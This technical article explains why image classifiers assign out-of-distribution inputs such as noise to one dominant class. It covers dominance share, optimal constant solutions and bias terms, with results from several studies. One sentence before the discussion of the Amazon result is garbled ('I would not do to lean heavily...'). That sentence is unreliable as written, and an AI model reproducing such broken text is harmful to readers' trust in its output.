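# Why classifiers send out-of-distribution inputs to one dominant class, and how to control which class it is

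## What a dominant class is and how to measure one

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. The list comes from the training data, which consists of thousands or millions of correctly labeled pictures. A classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and birds will give one of those three labels even to a picture of a bicycle, a badly blurred frame or television static. When a classifier labels a set of unfamiliar pictures, it often gives one label to far more of them than any other. That label is called the dominant class for the set.

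Which class is dominant can matter a good deal. Suppose a classifier on a production line labels pictures of parts "sound" or "faulty", and condensation fogs the camera lens. If it labels most foggy pictures "faulty", the line stops and somebody wipes the lens, but if it labels most of them "sound", the factory ships bad parts. Two networks that are equally accurate on clear pictures can differ completely in how they label foggy ones, and a test on clear pictures will not reveal the difference.

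### From a picture to a label

The layers of the cat, dog and bird network turn the pixels of a picture into a list of numbers, the features, which respond to things like fur texture or the outline of a beak. The last layer then computes a raw score for each class. This score is the logit, and for class $k$ it is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

where $h$ is the list of features, $w_k$ holds the weights that class $k$ puts on them, and $b_k$ is the bias term, a constant that the network adds whatever the picture shows. Say a photograph of a tabby produces logits of 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.5 for bird. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

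$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In this example, softmax gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit, which is cat. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted label would still be cat if the probabilities were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

Training adjusts the weights and bias terms to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For the tabby, the loss is 0.20, but it would have been 2.20 if the correct label had been dog. The optimiser lowers the average loss over the training pictures. Pictures unlike those are not part of the average, so what the network does with them is a side effect of training.

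The bias terms show how a side effect of this kind can favour one class. Imagine a picture that activates none of the features, so that $h$ is all zeros. The logits then equal the bias terms. If those are 0.2, 0.0 and −0.1, the probabilities come to 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, and the label is cat. Every other picture that leaves the features at zero gets exactly the same output. (This is a limiting case. Static or a bicycle will usually activate something, and the earlier layers have bias terms too.)

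### What counts as out of distribution

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, such as a new photograph of a cat for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs of cats, dogs and birds. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) follows the common practice of dividing the differences into two kinds. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images change, as when snow or blur degrades a photograph of a cat. Semantic shift means that the object belongs to a class absent from the training data. Pure noise, which contains no object, is a further category, often used in experiments because it is quick and easy to generate in large quantities.

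The families need separate treatment because a label means something different in each. A blurred cat still has a correct label, so a network that outputs cat is right. A bicycle has no correct label on the list, but it may resemble one class more than the others. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) describes a photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston. The network, Inception-v4, had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and boxing is not among them. Its top answer was volleyball, with probability 0.38, and its five leading answers were all related to sport. This doesn't show that volleyball is a default label, because the network detected something sporting in the picture and chose the nearest available class. Noise doesn't resemble any class, at least to a human eye, so a concentration of noise inputs in one class is better evidence of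 a default.

Out-of-distribution test sets also need to be checked for objects from known classes. When Yang and colleagues built a collection of 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's standard 1,000, they found that an earlier test set counted "pastry dough" as unknown, although "dough" is an ImageNet class. If a classifier labelled many of those images "dough", it would be correct, but an experimenter could mistake "dough" for a dominant class. Some other pairs of classes, such as viola and violin, were so alike that human labellers could not reliably tell them apart.

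### Detection, confidence and the label itself

Writing about unfamiliar inputs tends to conflate three questions: whether anything flags the input as unfamiliar, how confident the network is, and which label it outputs.

An OOD detector computes a score for each input and flags the input as out of distribution if the score is below a threshold. The detector sits on top of a classifier and doesn't change the predicted label. Its score can change a lot even when the label stays the same. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in slightly on a photograph of an ostrich, the predicted label did not change, but the ranking of the photograph's score fell by 38.4% under one detector, ViM, and by 39.6% under another, ReAct.

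Confidence is the probability of the predicted label. The simplest detector uses confidence as its score, which is probably why people confuse the two, but neither determines the label. Suppose the cat, dog and bird network receives a thousand pictures for which its output comes almost entirely from its bias terms. It labels every one cat with a confidence of 0.39, not much above the 0.33 of an even guess. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags all thousand, so confidence is low and detection works even though every picture gets the same label.

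*Cautious Deep Learning* ran 100 images of random noise through Inception-v4 and found that kite had the highest average probability, 0.0836, followed by envelope at 0.0314. An even guess over 1,000 classes would give each 0.001, so kite looks like a favourite, although its average probability is low. But the average doesn't show how many of the images had kite as their predicted label. The paper gives a standard error of 0.028. If that figure describes the spread between images, kite's probability was similar on all of them, and kite may well have been the predicted label for most. If it is the error of the mean over 100 images, the spread between images must have been about 0.28, which would mean that kite's probability was near 1 on roughly eight images and near 0 on the rest. Counting predicted labels is therefore a better test, because the same average can occur with or without a dominant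 class.

### Counting labels

The measurement needs no access to the inside of the network. Choose several families of OOD input, keep them apart, run each through the trained network, and record the predicted label every time. For a family of $N$ inputs, let $n_k$ be the number that received label $k$, and let $q_k = n_k/N$. The dominance share is the largest of these fractions. The effective number of classes is the exponential of their entropy:

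$$D = \max_k q_k, \qquad C_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big)$$

Labels that never occur add nothing to the entropy sum. Entropy is zero when every input gets the same label and $\ln K$ when the inputs are split equally among $K$ labels. Its exponential therefore ranges from 1 to $K$ and can be read as an effective number of classes.

Suppose a classifier assigns 1,000 noise images to four classes, with counts of 820, 100, 50 and 30. The dominance share is 0.82. The four terms of the entropy are 0.163, 0.230, 0.150 and 0.105, which add up to 0.648, so the effective number of classes is $e^{0.648}$, or about 1.9. The counts are therefore roughly as concentrated as an even split between two classes. The effective number also depends on how the images outside the top class are distributed, while the dominance share does not. If the other 180 images were spread over 90 classes,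 two images each, the dominance share would still be 0.82, but the effective number would rise to 3.6.

If the inputs are independent, the standard error of the share $D$ over $N$ inputs is $\sqrt{D(1-D)/N}$. For a share of 0.82, that is 0.012 with 1,000 images and nearly 0.04 with 100, the number used in some published experiments.

Running the same count on ordinary test pictures, with equal numbers from each class, gives a baseline. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) did this in effect in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. They measured the entropy of the responses over 16 categories, which has a maximum of 4 bits. Two to the power of the entropy in bits gives the effective number of categories, which is 16 at the maximum. On undistorted colour photographs, three well-known networks spread their responses evenly over the categories, so low entropy on distorted pictures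 reflects the distortion.

Researchers sometimes use the same count for other purposes. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, used it to find which classes attract outliers, so that they could penalise those classes more heavily in training. They ran a trained network on a set of OOD examples and divided the number of predictions for each class by the total. For a task in which the network labels every pixel of a street scene, they pasted foreign objects into 10,000 scenes and counted the labels of the pasted pixels. The distribution was very uneven, and they describe this unevenness as general across their tasks.

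The clearest figures for complete label shares on noise come from *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022). They generated Gaussian noise, in which pixel values follow a bell curve, and matched its mean and variance to the training data. They fed 100 of these images to four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 1,000 to four networks trained on ImageNet. The last column below is calculated from their percentages using the formula above.

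| Training data | Network | Most frequent label | Dominance share | Effective classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet40 | cat | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiaResNet164 | cat | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet110 | cat | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet56 | bird | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | BN-Inception | chain mail | 0.993 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | prayer rug | 0.936 | 1.3 |
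| ImageNet | VGG16 | doormat | 0.989 | 1.07 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | window screen | 0.788 | 2.1 |

For each ImageNet network, the effective number of predicted classes is at most about two out of 1,000, and the dominant class differs from network to network. Matching the mean and variance rules out the explanation that the noise was far brighter or darker than anything in training. The noise still does not look like a photograph, and other kinds of noise could produce other dominant classes.

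### Keep the families apart

Measuring the dominant class separately for each type of out-of-distribution input can reveal differences that a single pooled number hides. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) describes a network trained only on cats and dogs that labelled every random-noise image as cat. It also labelled most pictures of other things, such as vehicles and birds, as cat, but it labelled 72.5% of horses as dog.

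The network labels all the noise images cat and most of the horses dog, but pooling equal numbers of the two hides this. In the pool, it labels about 64% of the images cat and 36% dog, and the effective number of classes is 1.9 out of a possible 2, which looks like a mild preference for cat. The problem gets worse with more classes. If noise went entirely to one class, blurred photographs to another and unknown objects to a third, an equal mix of the three would have a dominance share of one third.

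A high share on one kind of unknown object is weak evidence of a default, because the object may resemble the class it is assigned to. The horses, for example, have four legs and fur, so dog is a reasonable label for them. Testing many kinds of unknown object shows whether they are mostly assigned to the same class, as they were here with cat.

Classifiers sometimes give an out-of-distribution input the label of the training picture it most resembles. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, withheld one class from training, showed the trained network pictures of that class, and measured how often the predicted label matched the label of the most similar training picture. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ordinary networks matched it 49% of the time when similarity was measured by raw pixel values, compared with about 11%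 expected by chance among the nine remaining digits. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 24% by pixels and 82% when similarity was measured using a second network's features. The match rate beat chance in all 80 networks that the paper tested for this.

This result does not rule out a dominant class. If most pictures of an unseen class have the same nearest neighbour class, a network that assigns each picture to its nearest neighbour class will also give most of them the same label, so the match rate alone cannot distinguish the two behaviours. But the result is evidence against the idea that a network ignores unfamiliar inputs and falls back on a constant answer. Unseen digits and animals have structure that the network can use, so its bias toward a default label may be much weaker on them than on noise.

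### Comparing with the training labels

A dominant class may just be the most common label in the training data, which should be checked before looking for a deeper explanation. A network that ignored its input would minimize cross-entropy loss by always outputting the training label frequencies as its probabilities. This output is called the optimal constant solution. If 40% of the training pictures were cats, 35% dogs and 25% birds, the network would assign those probabilities to every unfamiliar picture, and cat would be the dominant class.

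A network that output exactly 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for every input would always predict cat, so its dominance share would be 1.0, not 0.40. The training frequencies should therefore be compared with the average softmax probabilities over the OOD inputs. For the predicted labels, the right comparison is only whether the dominant class is also the most frequent class in training.

Each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has the same number of training pictures, so class frequency gives no reason to favour cat or bird. For ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues showed photographs from 16 everyday categories, in equal numbers, to people and to three ImageNet-trained networks, adding increasing amounts of random noise. At a moderately high noise level, AlexNet answered bottle for 92.32% of the images and GoogLeNet for 85.71%, while VGG-16 answered dog for 62.50%. People still spread their answers over all the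 categories. The networks' favoured categories did not match the category frequencies in the ImageNet training data, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks were not converging to their prior distribution.

Because of the trap just described, a mismatch between response counts and frequencies would not prove this by itself. The disagreement between the networks is the convincing evidence. All three had the same training labels, and therefore the same most frequent category, yet one network favoured bottle and another favoured dog. The dominant class also changed with the type of distortion, for example between noise and low contrast, which a fixed set of frequencies cannot explain either.

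When the training data is very imbalanced, class frequencies do affect the labels that OOD inputs receive. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) sorted OOD inputs by whether a detector had caught them. The predicted labels were sensitive to the training class frequencies among the inputs the detector missed, but not among those it caught. Counting labels only after a detector filters the inputs will therefore give a different result from counting them all, and the dominance share should be computed from the unfiltered set.

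According to the same paper, when the highest of ten probabilities is only 0.12, tiny differences decide the predicted label and the counts become noisy. This is true if the differences vary from image to image, but if they come from a constant, as in the example with the bias terms, even a tiny difference tips every image toward the same class. Recording the gap between the two highest logits along with the label shows how firm the preference is and how small a change to the network could reverse it.

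### A million noise images

The largest experiment of this kind is in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019). It adapts a technique from the study of human vision, in which an observer looks at patches of random noise and picks out those that seem to contain a target. Averaging the chosen patches gives a rough picture of what the observer was looking for. Borji and Lin used neural networks as the observer. They generated about a million noise images for each dataset, sorted them by predicted label, and averaged each group. They were mainly interested in the averages, but the sorting also shows which classes the networks assign to noise.

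On MNIST, Borji and Lin used a small convolutional network, the standard type for images, which classified 99.2% of real test digits correctly. It labelled most of the million noise images 8. Neither a plain fully connected network nor a recurrent one labelled any noise image 1. Borji and Lin suggest that noise may be labelled 8 because 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. This seems to conflict with another of their results. When they fed the ten averages back into the network, it classified each as the expected digit except the average for 8, which it classified as 2. If noise images were labelled 8 because they contained parts of an 8, their average should look like an 8.

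Noise images given the same label still carry, on average, a faint trace of that digit. Using each group's average as a template and assigning each real digit to the template it overlaps with most classifies 25.8% of digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance. On CIFAR-10, people can't recognize anything in the averages, but they classify 23.71% of real test pictures correctly when used as templates.

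Counts for all ten classes are available for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They are for a different sort of noise, which Borji and Lin made by combining small striped patches in random proportions, within a range set by the training pictures, so the images have a little structure. Of one million images, 484,047 went to class 8 (bags), 216,121 to class 2 (pullovers) and 183,858 to class 6 (shirts), while only three went to sandals. The dominance share is 0.48 and the effective number of classes is about 4.1, so one class clearly leads, but the result is far from the near-total collapse in most rows of the earlier table.

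Borji and Lin also changed the bias terms of an MNIST network directly and tested it on digits mixed with noise. Raising the bias terms in the fully connected layers made the network output the target digit at higher noise levels for all ten digits, and lowering them had the opposite effect. The same change in the convolutional layers helped some digits and hurt others. Changing constants near the output is therefore enough to change the labels of noisy images, though other factors may also contribute.

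For ImageNet they took seven ready-made networks and counted the classes that received none of the million images.

| Network | Empty classes (of 1,000) | Classes with at least one image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 539 | 461 |
| ResNet152 | 564 | 436 |
| MnasNet | 922 | 78 |
| VGG-19 | 994 | 6 |
| DenseNet201 | 998 | 2 |
| SqueezeNet | 999 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 999 | 1 |

For SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet the dominance share must be exactly 1, since every image went to one class. For the other models the table gives only an upper limit on the effective number of classes. ResNet101's predictions covered 461 labels, but nine in ten images could still have gone to just one of them. Borji and Lin think that a larger sample would fill more classes. That may be true for the two ResNets, but a larger sample will make little difference for GoogLeNet. All of its million images went to one class, so the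 combined rate of all other labels is below about three in a million.

A more serious problem is the size of the images. The networks had been trained on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, but Borji and Lin gave them noise images of 32 by 32, about a fiftieth of the area, to save computing time. They acknowledge this and say it would be better to use full-size noise or to train the networks on small images. The size matters because a ResNet shrinks its input by a factor of 32 in each direction before the last layer, which reduces a full-size picture to a 7 by 7 grid and a small noise image to a single cell. The noise also contained faint traces of CIFAR-10 photographs, because it was made from them with the striped-patch method, so it was not pure white noise.

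Real ImageNet photographs at 32 by 32 pixels would have made a good control. If GoogLeNet also put those in one class, the result would be due mainly to the image size rather than the noise. Without that control, the counts of empty classes are hard to interpret. Better evidence that ImageNet networks concentrate noise on a few labels comes from Menn and colleagues and, for photographs with noise added, from Geirhos and colleagues, who used full-size images of 224 by 224 pixels.

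## Why a network's constants decide the label of unfamiliar inputs

In the cat, dog and bird example, a picture that activated none of the features got its label from the bias terms alone. Real unfamiliar pictures do activate some features, but Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that trained networks often come close to this case. The less an input resembles the training data, the more the output tends to move toward one constant, which is often near the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best output for a network that ignores its input.

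Kang and colleagues propose that an unfamiliar input leaves only a weak signal in the later layers, so the output comes mostly from the model constants, the parts of the computation that do not depend on the input. They also propose that training leaves the output of these constants close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that would minimize training loss if the model ignored its input. If both claims are true, the constants should also determine the label of many unfamiliar inputs, although Kang and colleagues did not count the predicted labels.

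### Deriving the optimal constant solution

For $N$ training examples with labels $y_i$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, the OCS is

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

where $f$ is a single output used for every example.

Take cross-entropy first, and let $\pi_k$ be the fraction of training examples with label $k$. If the network always outputs the probabilities $p_k$, its average loss is

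$$-\sum_k \pi_k \ln p_k = -\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k + \sum_k \pi_k \ln\frac{\pi_k}{p_k}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the training labels, which the network can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when $p_k = \pi_k$ for every class. The matching logits are $\ln \pi_k + c$ for any constant $c$, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

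In the earlier example of 40% cats, 35% dogs and 25% birds, the OCS has a loss of 1.08, only slightly below the 1.10 of an even guess.

With squared error, the constant $f$ that minimizes the average of $(f - y_i)^2$ is the mean of the labels, since the derivative is zero there. If the labels are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the mean for each class is again its frequency. Kang and colleagues instead trained their squared-error networks to predict a payoff of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the mean payoff for naming any one class is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so the OCS is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining.

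They also used a loss for numerical labels, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. A network trained with it outputs a mean and a standard deviation, such as an estimate of somebody's age and its margin of error. Its OCS is the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels. That standard deviation is usually much larger than the one the network outputs for a familiar input.

### Outputs on eight datasets

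Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each one on data that differed from its training set.

| Training data | Test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes with artificial corruptions | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | artistic renditions, and sketches | ResNet50 |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS living-17 | the same classes, other subclasses | ResNet18 |
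| BREEDS non-living-26 | the same classes, other subclasses | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| SkinLesionPixels | patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace, labelled with ages | blurred faces | VGG-style |

DistilBERT is a transformer, the type of network now standard for text, and the others are convolutional networks.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a second, simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. For images, they used a linear classifier on features from a pretrained ResNet18. The OOD score is this classifier's average predicted probability that a test input came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

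They then measured how far the main network's outputs were from the OCS. For cross-entropy and the Gaussian loss, they averaged the KL divergence between each output and the OCS over the test set. For squared error, they used the squared distance. They repeated the training five times to see how much the results varied.

The distance fell as the OOD score rose. This held for all three losses and for both natural and artificial shifts, with exceptions such as inputs optimised to fool the network. Kang and colleagues calculated the distance for each input before averaging, so the trend can't come from confident outputs for different classes cancelling out.

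A simpler explanation would be that unfamiliar inputs make all of a network's outputs small. With cross-entropy and balanced classes, both explanations predict the same result, because logits of zero give every class the same probability, which is the OCS. They differ for the Gaussian loss, where moving toward the OCS means a larger standard deviation. In networks trained with this loss on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the predicted variance grew as Kang and colleagues rotated the digits further or added more noise, which small outputs alone would not explain.

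Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set can get a high OOD score even if the main network would classify it well. For example, the second classifier could easily recognise a set of training pictures that all share one feature. Kang and colleagues also warn that the distances are comparable only between test sets with roughly the same mix of labels.

I would not do to lean heavily on the Amazon result.

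The Amazon result deserves less weight than the others because Kang and colleagues enlarged the shift by keeping only misclassified reviews. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so their predictions on these reviews might be closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS) even if the reviews came from the original users. Amazon was also the only dataset tested with a transformer, so there is little evidence about transformers in general.

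All these test sets keep the original classes, so the experiments cover covariate shift. They don't include pure noise or objects from unknown classes, so applying the result to those inputs is an extrapolation.

### How the signal fades

To see where the input's contribution goes, Kang and colleagues split the network at layer $i$:

$$f(x) = g_{i+1}\big(\sigma(W_i\,\phi_i(x) + b_i)\big)$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the list of features that reaches the layer, $W_i$ is the layer's weight matrix, $b_i$ is its bias vector, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $g_{i+1}$ represents the remaining layers. Only the term $W_i\phi_i(x)$ depends on the input.

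A weight matrix scales some directions more than others. For example, a matrix that doubles the first feature and multiplies the second by 0.1 turns the features (5, 0) into a vector of length 10, but (0, 5) into one of length 0.5. If the bias terms have length 1, they are a tenth as long as the first vector and twice as long as the second. Training shapes the matrices to respond to the features of training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce features that point partly in other directions, so these features shrink layer after layer, while the bias terms stay the same.

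Kang and colleagues checked this on a four-layer MNIST network with rotated digits and on a CIFAR-10 ResNet20 with noisy images. They divided the average squared length of $W_i\phi_i(x)$ on the altered images by its average on ordinary ones. In the later layers, this ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell further with each layer.

They then calculated the fraction of the features' squared length that lay along a weight matrix's top singular vectors, the directions to which the matrix responds most strongly. That fraction also fell as the pictures became less familiar, which supports poor alignment as the reason for the shrinking.

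Setting $W_k\phi_k(x)$ to zero at a late layer $k$ and running the rest of the network isolates the effect of the constants, giving the output $g_{k+1}(\sigma(b_k))$. This output closely matched the optimal constant solution (OCS) for both a cross-entropy network and a squared-error network. The squared-error match is more convincing. Under cross-entropy with balanced classes, constants that were near zero for any reason would match the OCS, but the squared-error OCS is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, which the constants are unlikely to match by accident.

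The trends were similar in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions. They also appeared in networks without normalisation and in networks with batch or layer normalisation, which rescale the features inside a network and which one might expect to undo the shrinking.

The measurements show that the shrinking and the approach to the OCS occur together. Changing the constants and observing the labels tests cause more directly. Borji and Lin ran a small test of this kind by raising and lowering bias terms.

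### What the theorems assume and show

Kang and colleagues also proved three results about a simplified network that sorts inputs of length at most 1 into two classes, +1 and −1, by the sign of its single output, $f(x)$. The network has no bias terms and uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, as its nonlinear function. The loss for an input $x$ with label $y$ is $e^{-y f(x)}$, and training follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

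Proposition 4.1 assumes that $y f(x)$ is at least some margin $\gamma$ on every training example and that the weight matrices are limited in size. With enough training data, the features of familiar (in-distribution) inputs then have an average length of at least roughly $\gamma / C_0$ in every layer, where $C_0$ is an upper bound on how much the layers together can magnify a signal. Shorter features could not produce the required margin. For example, if the output must reach 2 and the remaining layers can magnify by at most 4, the features must have a length of at least 0.5.

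Theorem 4.1 turns to unfamiliar inputs. It assumes that a small network could fit the training data with a margin of 1, and it considers a deeper and wider network trained on the same data. Earlier work had found that gradient flow favours solutions with small weights, and that in deep, wide networks the weight matrices of such solutions are close to rank one. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction and sends everything perpendicular to it to zero. According to the theorem, each layer has a direction of this kind. If the features of OOD inputs have an average component of at most $\epsilon$ along it in any one layer, the average size of the output is at most about

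$$C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

for a network with $L$ layers, where $C_2$ is another constant.

Kang and colleagues hypothesise that OOD features miss the direction, since training never optimised the network for such inputs, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem's bound is also loose. For a fixed $C_2$, the second term in the brackets approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, so even when $\epsilon$ is zero the bound approaches $C_0$, which already limits the output for every input of length at most 1, familiar or not. The layer-by-layer measurements are therefore better evidence of shrinking than the theorem.

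Proposition 4.2 concerns a network with a single bias term added at its end. It shows that training pushes this term in the direction of the sum of the labels of the margin points, which are the training examples that the network separates by the smallest margin. If 60 margin points are labelled +1 and 40 are labelled −1, the sum is +20 and the bias favours +1. When the margin points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias favours the more common class, as the OCS does. The proposition assumes this match without proving it. Even in a balanced training set, the margin points could split 11 to 9, and the bias would then favour one class although both are equally common.

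### From the constants to the label

Applying these findings to predicted labels requires an inference, because distance to the OCS doesn't determine dominance share. With ten balanced classes, the OCS gives each class a probability of 0.1. If a network gives cat 0.12 and each other class about 0.098 on every noise image, the KL divergence from the OCS is only 0.002, out of a possible 2.3, but the dominance share is 1. If the class that gets 0.12 instead varies from image to image, with each class getting it equally often, the divergence is still 0.002 but the dominance share is 0.1.

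The mechanism makes the first case more likely, since the constants are the same for every input. When classes are balanced, the OCS is an exact tie between them. The trained constants only approximate this tie, so one class is almost always slightly ahead, and any input with a weak enough signal gets that class's label.

A small example shows how this works. Take a last layer with two features and three classes:

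| Class | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.08 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.05 |

The weights point in three evenly spaced directions, so they favour no class overall. A familiar input with features (6, 0) has logits of 6, −2.92 and −3.05, and the network predicts class 1 with a probability above 0.999. If the features shrink to (0.02, 0), the logits become 0.02, 0.07 and −0.06. The network now predicts class 2 with a probability of 0.35, even though the features still point exactly toward class 1.

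If the features can point in any direction with equal likelihood, the share of inputs labelled class 2 depends on their length as follows.

| Length of features | Share labelled class 2 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.06 | 0.78 |
| below 0.046 | 1.00 |

The bias terms hardly affect the label when the signal vector has an ordinary length, so a test on familiar pictures would not reveal their effect. When the vector is shorter than 0.046, it cannot overcome the bias terms, whatever its direction. The share of inputs assigned to the dominant class depends on the vector's length relative to the gaps between the bias terms.

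This fits the noise results of Menn and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 networks put most or all noise images in one class although the training classes were equal in size. Those results don't prove that the constants were responsible. A direct check would be to compute $g_{k+1}(\sigma(b_k))$ for a trained network and compare its top class with the class the network predicts most often for noise. Kang and colleagues computed this output but compared it only with the OCS.

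*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related tie between logits. They trained networks on balanced classes, with noise replacing almost all of each training picture, and tested them on clean pictures. For very wide networks trained with squared error, they derived that each logit is the sum of a constant shared by all classes, a random fluctuation that differs between classes, and a weak signal from the picture. The shared constant doesn't affect which logit is largest, so once the signal is weak enough, the fluctuation decides the label. This is only an analogy for out-of-distribution inputs, because the noise is in the training data. The fluctuation also comes from chance overlaps between the test picture and the training noise, so it may favour different classes for different pictures.

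### When some classes are more common

If 90% of the training examples belong to one class and 10% to another, the logits of the OCS differ by $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1 = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. The top two bias terms in the three-class example differed by 0.08, which decided the label of every input whose feature vector was shorter than 0.046. With weights as far apart as those of classes 1 and 2, a gap of 2.2 would raise that limit to about 1.27. When the output depends almost entirely on the constants, the network will therefore assign the majority class a probability near 0.9, and small changes in the constants will not change the label.

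*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* finds that predicted labels follow the training frequencies only among the OOD inputs that detectors miss. This seems at first to conflict with the explanation above, which implies that the most unfamiliar inputs should revert furthest toward those frequencies, because those inputs should also be the easiest to detect.

The difference probably arises because all three methods in this comparison used outlier data during training. One of them, Outlier Exposure, penalises a network when its probabilities on outliers are uneven, so the network learns to output nearly equal probabilities on inputs that resemble those outliers, whatever the class frequencies are. We therefore can't infer from this finding what a network trained without outlier data would do.

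The study also reports average probabilities for each class among the caught inputs and describes them as nearly even. For Outlier Exposure, they range from 0.11 to 0.16. Averages of complete softmax outputs over the same inputs would add up to 1, but these ten figures add up to 1.25, and those for another method, Energy, add up to 3.08. Each figure is probably the average confidence among only the inputs given that label, which can be similar across classes even when some labels are given far more often than others.

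Class frequency can affect the label of OOD inputs that a detector misses, even when the signal hasn't faded. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given a picture is proportional to how well the picture fits the class multiplied by how common the class is. If a picture fits two classes equally well and one is nine times as common, a well-trained network should favour that class by nine to one. An OOD picture that looks familiar enough to get past a detector, but is ambiguous between classes, will tend to be labelled as the more common class.

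Choi and colleagues provide a better test, because they counted the labels assigned by networks that had not yet been trained on any outlier data. They ran 300,000 pictures from TinyImages, a large collection of small images, through two ResNet18 networks. One was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and the other on an uneven version, in which the most common class has 100 times as many pictures as the rarest. The second column below assumes that class sizes fall by a constant factor from each class to the next, from airplane to truck, which is the usual way of building this dataset.

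| Class | Share of uneven training set | Labels, balanced training | Labels, uneven training |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 40% | 11.5% | 25.0% |
| automobile | 24% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| bird | 14% | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| cat | 9% | 20.4% | 24.9% |
| deer | 5% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| dog | 3% | 11.9% | 8.5% |
| frog | 2% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| horse | 1% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| ship | 0.7% | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| truck | 0.4% | 16.2% | 3.5% |

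With uneven training, each of the five most common classes received more labels than before and each of the five rarest received fewer. The combined share of the common five rose from 49% to 80%. Frequency clearly matters, but these pictures did not revert all the way to the constants. If they had, almost all of them would have gone to airplane. Instead, cat received nearly as many labels as airplane with less than a quarter of the training pictures, and automobile received only 8%. The effective number of classes was 7.2, compared with 8.8 for balanced training. (Each set of counts seems to come from a single network, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.)

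The same test on CIFAR-100 suggests how resemblance and frequency combine. Five of the classes are people: baby, boy, girl, man and woman. In the uneven version, the classes get rarer in alphabetical order, so baby is among the most common and woman among the rarest. Together, the five received 15.1% of the labels with balanced training and 16.3% with uneven training. But man fell from 7.4% to 2.0% and woman from 2.6% to 0.04%, while baby rose from 1.5% to 6.2% and boy from 2.0% to 6.2%. Most likely, the pictures contained enough evidence for both networks to label them as people, and class frequency mainly affected which of the five labels they received.

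## When unfamiliar inputs receive a confident label instead

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a small fully connected network trained on MNIST had an average confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise and 83% on uniform noise. If constants decided the label of every unfamiliar input, a classifier trained on ten equally common classes would have a confidence of roughly 10% on noise. A network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had an average confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise, where an even guess would be 1%.

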